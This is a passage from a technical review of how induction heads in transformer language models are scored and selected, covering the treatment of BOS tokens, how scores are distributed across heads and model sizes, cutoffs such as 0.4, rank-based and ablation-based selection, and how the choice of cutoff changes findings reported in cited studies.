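Researchers comparing models therefore need to state how they handled BOS. Bajaj and colleagues don't say whether they used it, and their average score was about twice as high in a Mistral model as in Qwen2.5-7B. If they left BOS out, Mistral's heads could have lost their attention sink and put more attention on the target. If they included it, Qwen would have received an unfamiliar first token. Readers can't tell whether either effect contributed to the gap. Fedorchenko and Alumäe avoid this ambiguity by including BOS in the definition of their test sequence, which they use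 for Llama, Gemma and Ministral models. But their scores could still reflect differences in how strongly each model's heads attend to BOS.

### A comparison that would settle the size of the effect

No published study appears to compare induction scores for the same heads with and without BOS. The experiment would be cheap, because it needs no training. A researcher could draw one set of random sequences for each model and run every sequence in four forms:

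- without any extra token
- with one extra ordinary token at the front, which is not part of the repeated copy
- with one BOS token
- with two BOS tokens

Using the same random tokens in all four forms would remove most of the sampling error from the differences between their scores. The score should cover only queries in the second copy. The result for the first of those queries should be reported separately, as should each head's average attention to the first position.

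Adding an ordinary token at the start is the most informative addition because it keeps the repeated tokens out of the first position without supplying the BOS embedding. If it restored the scores as well as BOS did, the position would be the problem, and any spare token would fix it. If only BOS restored them, the model would depend on the BOS embedding, as Mistral's sink does. Score changes at the first query alone would point to the lost pair, while changes at every query would point to the sink or the previous-token heads.

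To separate those last two causes, a researcher could fix the previous-token heads' attention to its values from the run with BOS, then score the induction heads again without BOS. If the scores recovered, the drop came from the earlier heads. Testing Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia would cover models trained with and without BOS, including the one whose sink almost disappears without it.

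## How scores are distributed across heads and model sizes

The published evidence mostly suggests that induction scores form a continuum, with a large majority of heads near zero and a small minority spread over the rest of the range. This evidence is indirect, because most papers publish heat maps or lists of top heads and don't count the heads in each range. If scores run continuously from near 0 to near 1, any cutoff separates heads that behave almost alike. A cutoff is easiest to defend if scores fall into two groups with an empty range between them. For example, if no head in a model scored between 0.2 and 0.6, cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.5 would select the same heads.

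### Olsson and colleagues' small and large models

In a footnote to their definition of an induction head, Olsson and colleagues write that heads are imperfect at matching prefixes and copying, and that the measurements form "a continuum". They add that a clear subset of heads nevertheless does both far more than expected by chance.

By calculation, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.03 on their four-copy test if the score sums over matches. A head at 0.15 would therefore score five times chance and still fall below a cutoff of 0.4. The footnote supports the existence of induction heads but doesn't imply any particular cutoff.

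Their appendix adds that the distribution is "sharper in our small models than our full-size models". They don't define "sharper" or give a statistic for it, but they presumably mean that small models have fewer heads with intermediate scores. The comparison covers three series of models:

| Series | Layers | Heads in total (calculated) | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 | 12 to 72 | About 10 billion tokens |
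| Small, with MLP layers | 1 to 6 | 12 to 72 | About 10 billion tokens |
| Full-scale, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24 and 40 | 32, 72, 200, 512, 1,152 and 1,600 | At least 137 billion tokens (calculated from the training steps) |

The two series differ in more than size. The full-scale models also trained on an improved dataset, and some of their heads can attend only within a local window. Longer training alone might lower some scores, since Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores rise sharply early in training and then level off or decline slightly. Comparing the full-scale 6-layer model with the small 6-layer model that has MLP layers could separate these effects from the effect of size. The two have the same width and number of heads, so a difference between their distributions would have to come from something other than size.

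The plots can't show whether there is a gap. For models with more than 100 heads, Olsson and colleagues highlight a random sample of 100, weighted towards high scorers, and their plot of copying scores against prefix-matching scores leaves out the rest. In the 40-layer model, the sample is 6% of the heads. The weighting mostly removes low scorers, so a large model would look flatter than a small one even if both had the same distribution.

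Small models are also more likely to have wide gaps by chance, because they have fewer heads. Suppose a model's induction heads have scores drawn uniformly at random between 0.2 and 1. The widest empty stretch in that range would average 0.33 with five such heads, but only 0.07 with fifty. A cutoff that falls in a wide gap in a two-layer model may therefore fall among the scores of many heads in a larger one.

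In full-scale models with more than 16 layers, a few heads with high prefix-matching scores have negative copying scores, so they are not induction heads under Olsson and colleagues' definition. Even if a clear gap separated high prefix-matching scores from low ones, a cutoff in that gap would misclassify these heads as induction heads.

### How softmax can create two clusters

Two clusters of scores don't necessarily mean that there are two kinds of head. The softmax function turns a head's preference for the correct target into an attention weight along an S-shaped curve, which pushes most scores towards 0 or 1. Suppose that the target's lead in attention logits, D, varied evenly across heads from 0 to 10, with no clusters at all. If the other tokens compete equally, the scores would be distributed as follows:

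| Score | Two copies of 50 tokens | Two copies of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 29% of heads | 59% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 28% | 28% |
| Above 0.8 | 43% | 13% |

The middle of the range covers 60% of possible scores but contains only 28% of the heads, so a histogram would have a dip there. Lengthening the copies moves heads from the upper cluster to the lower one without changing the heads. Plotting ln(w/(1 − w)) instead of the score w would undo the curve and show whether the preferences themselves form two groups. None of the studies discussed here reports such a plot.

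### Open models from 70 million to 66 billion parameters

Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 31, score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. Evenly spread attention would score about 0.016 on their test, so all 31 are far above chance. They don't report how scores are distributed between 0.3 and 0.98, or how many heads fall just below 0.3. High-scoring heads appear in many different layers in both this model and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304 heads.

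OPT-66B has 4,608 heads in 64 layers. Heat maps by Bansal and colleagues show high prefix-matching scores in a small subset of heads, all in layer 31 or above. More heads have high copying scores, mostly in layer 41 or above. The paper gives no counts for either group.

A second measurement suggests that prefix matching is concentrated in fewer heads than copying is. Bansal and colleagues added up each type of score over all heads, then removed heads from least to most important for language tasks. The prefix-matching total fell little over the first 20% of heads removed and sharply only after 40%, while the copying total fell steadily from the start. But very different distributions can give the same total. In a model this large, 4,000 heads with scores of 0.01 would contribute as much as fifty heads with scores of 0.8.

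Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models have between 48 and 1,200 heads each. They call the low-scoring majority a "long tail" of heads that perform neither induction nor the function vector mechanism, in which a head's output carries a summary of the task in the prompt. Their appendix plots every head's induction and function vector scores, with box plots of the distribution in each model. Box plots show gaps between scores poorly, because when most heads score near zero, the induction heads all lie outside the box.

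The most direct evidence on model size is in the same appendix, where induction scores are similar overall across the 12 models. As model size increases, the highest score rises slightly and the average of the top 2% falls. The highest score would be expected to rise even if the distribution of scores stayed the same, because larger models have more heads, and the highest of 1,000 scores will usually exceed the highest of 50.

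The fall in the average score of the top 2% of heads is harder to interpret because the top 2% is one head in Pythia-70M and about 20 in Llama-2-7B. Suppose two models, with 144 and 1,024 heads, each had five heads at 0.9 and all the others at 0.05. The top 2% would average 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.26 in the larger one, although the gap between strong and weak heads is the same in both. The average could therefore fall because strong induction heads make up a smaller share of the total, even if scores don't become more graded.

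*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* lists the ten highest-scoring heads of several types in GPT-2 small, measured on 128 sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. Among duplicate-token heads, the top three score much higher than the rest, so a cutoff after the third would be natural. Induction scores decline more gradually, which suggests a continuum among the top scorers in this fairly small model.

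Oskin's measurements in Mistral-7B also suggest that many heads are intermediate cases. On passages from novels, induction targets received less than 2% of all attention, yet about 10% of the heads preferred those targets at least threefold over other tokens at the same distance. A head with this preference can still have a very low score. If it gives an average token 0.5% of its attention, tripling that gives the target only 1.5%. Weak preferences for induction targets therefore seem more common than high scores, at least on ordinary text.

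In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda ran repeated random tokens through about 40 open models and drew a heat map for each, with one cell per head. The models include small ones that he trained for interpretability research. He measured them all the same way, so the maps should be easier to compare with each other than scores from different papers. The accompanying text doesn't give the sequence length or any numerical scores, so anyone who wants to count the heads in each score range would have to rerun the test.

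The newer collection uses HeadVis, a tool for browsing a head's attention on large amounts of text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool with case studies of Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic. A month later, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for over 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. These pages could support a much larger survey, but Luger and colleagues compute their induction score on ordinary text, so their scores can't replace a distribution measured on random tokens.

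### What could flatten the distribution in larger models

One proposed explanation is that larger models divide induction among more heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which looks for the training examples that promote induction, gives some evidence that heads depend on each other in this way. It reports changes in the induction score of every head in two Pythia models. In the 14-million-parameter model, scores changed by at most about 0.1 and mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened significantly while others became stronger, which the paper describes as compensation.

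Heads can share the work without lowering their scores, because each has its own total weight of 1. Ten heads can all attend fully to the same target and all score 1. Scores fall only if heads divide the queries between them. If four heads each handled a quarter of the tokens and attended to the first position for the rest, each would score 0.25. Olsson and colleagues think some heads may specialise in certain tokens, but nobody seems to have tested whether this produces intermediate scores. Researchers could check the individual weights behind the average. A specialised head with a score of 0.25 would have some weights near 1 and many near 0, while a generally weak head would have most of them near 0.25.

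Heads with several roles are another possible cause. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with three unrelated behaviours, none of which is induction. It connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776, joins the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that mixed roles may explain why some heads lose induction score during training as their function vector score rises. In most models, the top function vector heads still rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, which would put them between the strongest induction heads and the low-scoring majority. This is the best evidence that mixed roles produce intermediate scores, but the explanation remains a conjecture. Yin and Steinhardt also consider a rival explanation, that these heads switch from induction to the more effective function vector mechanism. A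 second role would lower the score on random tokens only if it competed with induction on those tokens. The three behaviours in Haiku depend on particular kinds of token, most of which are rare in a random sequence.

There is good evidence that match length matters, since most of the heads that Oskin found respond more strongly to longer matches. But the effect is probably too small to turn a strong induction head into an intermediate one. By calculation, even a head that needed five matching tokens would lose only about 0.05 on Olsson and colleagues' test.

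Fuzzy matching could have a much larger effect. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in middle layers match on more abstract features. In a poem, one head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words share a vowel sound, then copies the line break as a literal induction head would. Other heads match words across languages, or match "aunt" with "uncle". Luger and colleagues say that the induction score doesn't track this behaviour because it counts only exact token matches.

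*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token induction heads from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words. Concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word rather than to the next token. Random tokens rarely form such words, so these heads may have little to match.

But fuzzy matching doesn't always lower the score. Olsson and colleagues describe three heads in their 13-billion-parameter model:

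| Behaviour on structured text | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation between English, French and German | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matching lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The two heads with more abstract behaviour have higher prefix-matching scores than the literal copier, so a head can match abstract patterns and still score highly on exact tokens. The line-matching head has the highest score of the three, though it puts only about 65% of its attention on the correct positions in its abstract task. Olsson and colleagues chose these examples partly because they meet the definition of an induction head, so the table doesn't show how often fuzzy heads score this high. Fuzzy matching should flatten the distribution only where heads have lost some of their ability to match exact tokens, and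 no study discussed here measures how common that is in larger models.

### Comparisons that fail

The three prefix-matching scores in that table are all above 0.61, the highest score possible on four copies if the weights are averaged over several matches. Olsson and colleagues' code therefore probably summed the weights or counted one match per query, so their scores don't need doubling before a comparison with Crosbie and Shutova's. The copy lengths still differ, with 25 tokens in Olsson and colleagues' test and 50 in Crosbie and Shutova's.

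Other comparisons have larger problems:

| Comparison | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models with OPT-66B | Bansal and colleagues average over copies of 25 to 223 tokens, which can pull heads sensitive to length towards the middle |
| Llama-3-8B with Yin and Steinhardt's models | Four copies against two, and Yin and Steinhardt don't say which total they divide by |
| Llama-3-8B with Claude Haiku 3.5 | Repeated random tokens against ordinary text |
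| Llama-3-8B with Mistral-7B | A share of total attention against a ratio to the average at the same distance |

Two papers can report similar percentages of induction heads by coincidence. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studies a model that stores keys and values in a shared compressed form, and finds five induction heads among 192, or 2.6%. That is close to the 3% in Llama-3-8B, but the five heads were identified on 64-token passages of children's stories. All five are in layer 12. The paper suggests that the compression causes this clustering, but a test on story text can't show whether other heads would perform induction on repeated random tokens.

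The high averages that Bajaj and colleagues report aren't comparable with Llama-3-8B's scores either. If only 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, the average across all its heads can't exceed about 0.32, even if every other head scores just below 0.3. With most heads near zero, the average would be far below the 0.34 they report for Llama-3.1-8B.

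## How cutoffs such as 0.4 are chosen

Researchers who need a list of induction heads either set a minimum score or take a fixed number of the highest-scoring heads. Tutorials often use a minimum of 0.4, but no known publication explains why. Most of the alternatives are also conventions, although a few recent studies have tried to set the cutoff using a measured baseline or the effect of removing heads.

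### Where 0.4 comes from

The 0.4 cutoff seems to come from ARENA's "Intro to Mech Interp" exercises, but the evidence is circumstantial. The blog post *Attention sink*, whose author had taken the ARENA course, includes a function that lists every head in GPT-2 with a score of 0.4 or more, measured on a BOS token followed by 25 random tokens and one repeat of them. Transformer Math uses 0.4 as the default cutoff when each copy is 50 tokens long, and says that only about five of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small score higher. Neither source explains why it uses 0.4.

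*Opening the box*, arena-in-12-weeks' guide to the ARENA exercises, says that students look for induction heads first in a two-layer attention-only model and later in GPT-2 small. It tells them to rank the heads by score, then inspect and ablate the best candidates, but gives no cutoff. The two-layer model in *induction_experiment.py*, whose code draws on the same exercises, has only 24 heads. If 0.4 started in ARENA, it was probably a rule of thumb for models small enough to check by eye.

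Cutoffs such as 0.4 don't come from the TransformerLens library either. Its demo draws a heat map of the scores, and its detector, listed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/head_detector.py* (2026), returns one score per head without labelling any head as an induction head.

A head that averages more than 0.5 puts more attention on the correct targets than on everything else combined, but a cutoff of 0.4 has no comparable obvious meaning.

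A rough cutoff was good enough for *Attention sink*, which used it only to select some induction heads to examine on ordinary text. On 128 tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset, all the selected heads attended overwhelmingly to the first token. The code would be less suited to counting induction heads because it scores each head on a single random sequence. If scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across sequences, heads with true averages between about 0.3 and 0.5 could fall on either side of the cutoff.

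### What 0.4 means in the TransformerLens detector

Applying 0.4 to the detector's scores would be a much stricter test than the one in the tutorials. By default, the detector divides the attention on correct targets by all the attention in the pattern, including the first copy. Its other method subtracts the average absolute difference per row from 1. The table gives calculated values for two copies of fifty tokens after BOS, with no positions excluded.

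| Score | Perfect head | Head with no weight on the target | Average weight on the target needed for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the second copy | 1.00 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Detector's default | 0.50 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Detector's absolute differences | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 |

According to the documentation, a score of 1 under the second method means a perfect match, but no head can reach 1 here because the ideal induction pattern is empty in the first copy's rows.

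The detector can also return a different score from the one requested. If a researcher supplies several sequences and asks for induction heads by name, the function calls itself on each sequence without passing on the other settings, so it uses the default method and includes BOS whatever the researcher chose. A head with an average weight of 0.85 on the target would score 0.42 by the default method and pass a cutoff of 0.4, although the absolute-difference method would give it 0.35.

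### Other fixed values

A tutorial for mlxterp, another interpretability library, applies a cutoff of 0.3 to scores measured on two copies of fifty tokens. Crosbie and Shutova also mention 0.3, but only to describe the scores in Llama-3-8B. Their test uses four copies, so the two values of 0.3 come from different measurements.

In the HAPAX study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) train a model without counting its errors on tokens that induction heads could predict. They use a cutoff of 0.8, at the other end of the range. A head can therefore count as an induction head in one study and fall well below the cutoff in another, even if both use the same test sequences.

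### The chance level

A natural starting point for a cutoff is the score of a head that spreads its attention evenly. At position q, such a head puts 1/q on the correct target. The queries in the second copy run from N + 1 to 2N, so its average score is:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=N+1}^{2N}\frac{1}{q} \approx \frac{\ln 2}{N}$$

The chance score is 0.014 for copies of 50 tokens and 0.0007 for copies of 1,000 tokens, so a score of 0.4 is about 29 times chance in the first test and about 580 times chance in the second.

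A cutoff set at a constant multiple of chance would differ at each length. The cutoff could instead be set by holding the target's lead in attention logits constant. At fifty tokens, a lead of 3.9 over competitors that all have the same logit gives a score of 0.4. The last two columns show the cutoffs calculated under each approach.

| Tokens per copy | Chance level | 0.4 as a multiple of chance | Cutoff at 29 times chance | Cutoff at a lead of 3.9 |
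|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.042 | 9 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 0.027 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 29 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 580 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

No head could pass a cutoff of 29 times chance on 16-token copies, because a score can't exceed 1. A constant lead avoids this problem but assumes that all other tokens receive equal attention. If a head's remaining attention goes mostly to the first position, its score hardly falls as length increases, and a cutoff of 0.03 would be far too lenient for it.

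Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, sets cutoffs as multiples of even attention. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, in which a random pair A B appears once and A returns at the end. For each head, Xu divides the attention from the final A to B by the attention that B would get from an even spread over the non-target positions:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the target}}{1/(T-k)}$$

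Here T is the number of tokens and k is the number of targets. The set of induction heads includes only heads with a selectivity of at least 50. A separate screen uses a minimum of 30 to classify heads into six types, including induction heads and heads that attend to the first token.

The code must divide by something smaller than the formula does, because the formula can't give a value above 255 on these sequences and Xu reports selectivities of a million or more for some previous-token heads. Under the formula, a selectivity of 50 means an attention weight of about 0.20, half the tutorials' cutoff. If the code instead divides by the head's own average attention to the other positions, a selectivity of 50 corresponds to a weight of about 0.16. If that average leaves out the first position, the weight could be much lower for heads that attend mostly to that position.

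### Selecting heads by rank

Crosbie and Shutova remove the top 1% and top 3% of heads, while Yin and Steinhardt use the top 2%. These rules fix the number of heads regardless of their scores. The table also shows a rule that takes the top 2% of heads in each layer, rounded to the nearest whole head, with a minimum of one.

| Model | Heads | Top 1% | Top 2% | Top 3% | Top 2% within each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
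| Pythia-70M | 48 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 6 (12.5% of all heads) |
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 12 (8.3%) |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 10.2 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 32 (3.1%) |
| OPT-66B | 4,608 | 46.1 | 92.2 | 138.2 | 64 (1.4%) |

Suppose that Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Llama-2-7B each had exactly five strong induction heads. Selecting the top 2% of heads, rounded to the nearest whole number, would miss four of them in Pythia-70M and two in GPT-2 small, and would add about 15 weak heads in Llama-2-7B. Code that rounds down would select two heads in GPT-2 small and none in Pythia-70M.

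Because the rule selects heads within each layer, it includes heads from layers that may have no induction heads. It selects a head from the first layer, for example, even though that layer can't have induction heads. In OPT-66B, all the heads with high prefix-matching scores are in layer 31 or above, so nearly half of the 64 selected heads would come from layers with no high-scoring heads. The rule also drops good candidates when they share a layer. *Through the Bottleneck* identified five induction heads in a single layer, and this rule would keep only one of them if that layer had fewer than 75 heads.

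Some studies use a fixed number of heads instead of a percentage. *Interpretability in the Wild*, which traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, describes heads as "among the 5 heads with the highest induction score". Here the ranking is a check on heads already found by another method, so the exact cutoff matters less. Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.5% of those in Llama-2-7B.

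A small experiment shows how selecting a fixed number of high-scoring heads can fail in a larger model. *Induction heads across three different models* compares the damage from removing the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B with the damage from removing each of 20 random sets of five other heads. In GPT-2 and Pythia, removing the high scorers did more damage. Moderators of the forum LessWrong rejected the post, partly over its quality, so its results need replication.

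In Qwen, which has 336 heads, removing the top five raised the median prediction error on the second copy from 0.069 to 0.455, but removing three of the random sets raised it more. Removing the top 12, roughly the same share as five heads in GPT-2, raised the error to 9.504, compared with 2.284 for the worst random set. The percentage rule worked better here, but it doesn't explain why removing five heads was enough to pass the test in Pythia, which had 14 high-scoring heads to Qwen's 12.

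Selecting heads by rank is less sensitive to copy length than using a fixed cutoff, and it lets researchers remove the same number of heads from each group they compare. Its main weakness is that it always selects some heads, even in a one-layer model that can't have induction heads. Publishing the lowest selected score, which could be near zero in a model with few strong heads, would show how weak the last selected head was.

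### Baselines from control runs

The chance formula assumes that attention is spread evenly, which is true of few trained heads, and it doesn't identify heads that attend by distance alone. Researchers could detect those heads by replacing the second copy with fresh random tokens and averaging the same diagonal. A purely positional head would score about the same on both sequences, while an induction head would score much higher on the repeated one.

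*induction_experiment.py* already has code for this control. It keeps BOS and the first 63 tokens, then replaces the other 63 with new random ones. The script uses these sequences to test which heads it can remove, but they would work equally well as a baseline for attention.

A randomly initialised model is a weaker baseline because it doesn't reveal the positional biases that heads learn during training. It also adds little information beyond the chance formula. Xu notes that first-layer heads in Pythia models start with attention spread across all positions, so their scores should be close to the value the formula gives.

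Xu also measures a noise floor in the trained model by computing selectivity for a random target position 500 times. In Pythia 1B, 33 of the 128 heads (25.8%) have selectivity for the real target above the 99th percentile of this noise, compared with about one expected by chance. The share is 27.3% in OLMoE 1B-7B, a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 4.7% in OLMo 1B.

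These heads respond to the target more than noise can explain, but most have too little effect to matter in Xu's ablations, which identify sets of three to six induction heads. Xu therefore uses a low minimum selectivity of 2 only to narrow the search, then tests the remaining heads by ablating them.

A significance test has the same limitation, because with enough sequences it can detect very small differences. If the difference between the repeated and control runs had a standard deviation of 0.05 across sequences, a thousand sequences would give a standard error of 0.0016. A head that scored only 0.005 higher on the repeated tokens would pass at three standard errors. Control runs are therefore better for rejecting false candidates than for deciding how strong an induction head should be.

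### Gaps in the sorted scores

Another approach is to sort the scores and put the cutoff in the widest gap. The cutoff then adapts to the copy length and scoring rule, and small sampling errors won't move a head across a wide gap. But this method produces a cutoff even if the scores form a continuum, with no clear separation between heads.

The widest gap can also be in the wrong place. Suppose the five highest scores in a model are 0.95, 0.60, 0.55, 0.35 and 0.20, and the rest are below 0.10. The widest gap is between 0.95 and 0.60, so the rule would leave out two heads that put more than half their attention on the correct targets.

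A researcher could guard against this by setting a minimum width for the gap before looking at the scores, and concluding that the model has no natural cutoff if no gap is wide enough. The gap should also reappear on a new set of random tokens. Even that wouldn't prove there are two kinds of head, because softmax can create two clusters from evenly spread preferences.

### Cutoffs tuned to an ablation effect

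Researchers use ablation to base the cutoff on how much the heads contribute to the model's performance. For each of several possible cutoffs, they remove all heads that score above it and measure how much performance drops. They look for the highest cutoff that still captures nearly the whole drop.

Xu chose the minimum selectivity of 50 this way in Pythia 410M, where removing every head above it reduced performance on the induction test to zero. Xu then applied the same value to three larger models and later checked it with cutoffs of 2, 10, 30, 50 and 100:

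| Model | Performance before ablation | Best cutoff for the model | Share of the full effect at a cutoff of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 10 to 30 (11 to 6 heads) | 94% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 100 or more (2 heads) | 95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 30 to 50 (4 heads) | 100% |

This is a better justification than any published for 0.4, and it shows that the best cutoff differs between models. In Pythia 1B, a cutoff of 50 selects three heads, but Xu uses a cutoff of 30 and counts six heads in the full set. The additional heads probably combine induction with attention to the first token.

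The percentages are imprecise because the models rarely got the test right even before ablation. If performance means accuracy on the 2,000 test sequences, OLMo 1B was correct on 20, so the missing 5% of the effect is one sequence, and the missing 6% in Pythia 1B is about five. The check supports a cutoff of around 50 but can't distinguish it from nearby values.

Removing more heads tends to do more damage, whichever heads they are, so ablation needs a control. As a control, Xu removes the same number of random heads from the same layers. The measure of damage also matters. In *induction_experiment.py*, the cutoff is 0.1 on the estimated effect of removing a head. The measure is described in the code as the logit of the target token in the second copy, but it is computed as the average logit of the current token over the whole sequence, so it doesn't measure whether the model predicts the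 next token.

A few extreme values can also distort an average. In *Induction heads across three different models*, Pythia-160M had errors of about 102 at three positions, which raised its mean error to 8.90, while its median was 0.99. A cutoff chosen from the mean could depend mostly on those three positions.

Researchers who study inactive heads have a similar problem. Earlier work called a head dormant if its attention to the first token passed a threshold. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out that a head can also produce almost no output by attending to several tokens that carry almost no information. It argues that classifying heads by score isn't enough, and that researchers should also set the heads' outputs to zero and measure the effect.

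If researchers use ablation to choose the cutoff, they need a separate test to show that the chosen heads matter. Otherwise, a drop in performance partly reflects how they selected the heads. Testing on new random sequences would guard against chance results, while testing on a different task would show whether the heads matter for more than copying random tokens. The second test matters because, as *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains, induction heads can feed into more complicated mechanisms in ordinary text.

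### Doing without a cutoff

Researchers can answer many questions without a list of induction heads, and so without a cutoff. For example, to test whether stronger induction heads matter more, they can plot each head's induction score against the effect of removing that head. The plot preserves the difference between scores of 0.41 and 0.98, which a cutoff of 0.4 would discard.

Researchers who remove a group of heads still have to choose which heads to include. Bajaj and colleagues avoid relying on one choice by removing the top 1 to 300 heads in steps. The curve shows whether the damage comes from the first few heads or continues to build as weaker ones are removed. This takes more computation than a single ablation but needs no new induction scores.

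### The case for a fixed cutoff

A fixed cutoff is easy to state and reproduce. If the sequences, scoring rule and treatment of BOS are the same, it applies one standard to every model, and the number of heads above it can vary. Unlike a rank rule, it can select no heads.

A researcher can check whether a gap in the scores makes the exact cutoff unimportant by counting the heads that score above 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The difference between any two counts is the number of heads whose label depends on which of those cutoffs is used.

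A fixed cutoff is especially useful for following a model through training, because a rule that selects the top 2% of heads would return the same number before and after induction appears. Xu counts an induction head as formed at the first saved checkpoint where its selectivity reaches 50. In three models with about a billion active parameters, induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training. A higher cutoff would give the same date or a later one, and the delay would be longer if the score rose slowly.

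## How the choice of cutoff changes reported findings

Changing the cutoff changes which heads count as induction heads, even though the model and its scores stay the same. Some published findings hold at every cutoff tried, while others change in size or direction. Several findings come from studies that tried only one cutoff.

| Finding | Selections tried | Effect of a different selection |
|---|---|---|
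| Removing top heads harms pattern tasks more than removing random heads (Crosbie and Shutova) | Top 1% and 3% | The direction holds, but the size can change ninefold |
| Top heads help a model recall the next word in a list (Bajaj and colleagues) | 1 to 300 heads | In one model, the comparison with random heads reverses between 20 and 30 heads |
| Induction heads add little to few-shot accuracy if function vector heads stay in place (Yin and Steinhardt) | 1% to 20% removed, 2% spared | Reported across the sweep in large models, but only with 2% spared |
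| HAPAX training produces fewer strong induction heads (Sahin and colleagues) | Scores above 0.8 | The counts at lower cutoffs are not reported |
| Model size doesn't affect when induction heads emerge (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*) | No cutoff; dates come from a fitted curve | Not tested with dates based on a cutoff |

### Removing the top 1% and 3% of heads

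Crosbie and Shutova tested models on labelling tasks with examples in the prompt. In Repetition, the model labels a four-letter sequence "Foo" if it repeats a pair of letters, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. In the two-label version of WordSeq 1, it separates fruit–animal pairs such as "grape shark" from furniture–profession pairs such as "couch soldier". To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average on ordinary text. Each random control removed the same number of heads from the same layers.

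| Model and task | Examples | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Repetition | 10 | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, WordSeq 1, two labels | 10 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, WordSeq 1, two labels | 5 | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.1% | 51.6% | 78.8% |
| InternLM2-20B, Repetition | 10 | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
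| InternLM2-20B, WordSeq 2, four labels | 20 | 80.4% | 78.3% | 79.4% | 54.8% | 74.6% |

Removing the top heads hurt performance more than removing random heads in all 24 combinations of model, task and number of examples, at both the 1% and 3% cutoffs. This is good evidence that the top heads matter for these tasks, but the size of the effect depends on the cutoff. With ten examples of WordSeq 1, Llama's accuracy was 3 points lower than in the random control at 1% and 29 points lower at 3%. Researchers who tested only the 1% cutoff could have concluded that the task hardly needs induction heads.

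The results differ on Repetition because removing 1% of heads already brings Llama close to the 50% expected from guessing, so removing more can't lower accuracy much further. On WordSeq 1 with ten examples, the intact model is nearly perfect, and the remaining heads may compensate for the ten that were removed. With only five examples, removing the same ten heads lowers accuracy by 11 points. The measured effect of a given cutoff therefore depends on the number of examples.

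InternLM2's accuracy on Repetition is 72.5% with about 69 heads removed, almost the same as with 23 removed, so the extra 46 heads add little to this task. Accuracy is still well above guessing, so other parts of the model must support it. But on the four-label version of WordSeq 2, removing the same 46 heads makes a large difference. The best cutoff for one task may therefore miss most of the effect on another, even within the same model.

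Removing the top 3% of heads in Llama is roughly equivalent to using a cutoff of 0.3. A cutoff of 0.4 would remove fewer heads, so the loss on WordSeq 1 would probably be smaller than 30 points and could be much closer to 3.

Removing a larger group of heads may also remove functions other than induction. Crosbie and Shutova tested this by leaving the heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. For the top 3% of heads in Llama, this lowered the score on WordSeq 1 with ten examples by 17.2 points, compared with 30.0 for removing the heads. Dividing the two attributes about 57% of the loss to induction attention, if the two effects are directly comparable. They may not be, because in InternLM2 blocking this attention usually lowered scores more than removing the heads did. A head that can't attend to its usual target still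 produces an output, which could pass wrong information to later layers.

The random control may also have a weakness, because the paper doesn't say whether the draw excluded heads already in the induction group. If it didn't, and three of a layer's 32 heads were in that group, each random pick from the layer would have about a 9% chance of choosing one. Any overlap would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

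### Removing heads one step at a time

Bajaj and colleagues show that a result can change sharply within a small range of selections. They removed heads in steps and repeated their test with one recurring word from a list of 500. The table shows the probability that the base Gemma-2-9b model assigned to the correct next word.

| Heads removed | Highest-scoring heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
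| None | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.048 |
| 30 | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

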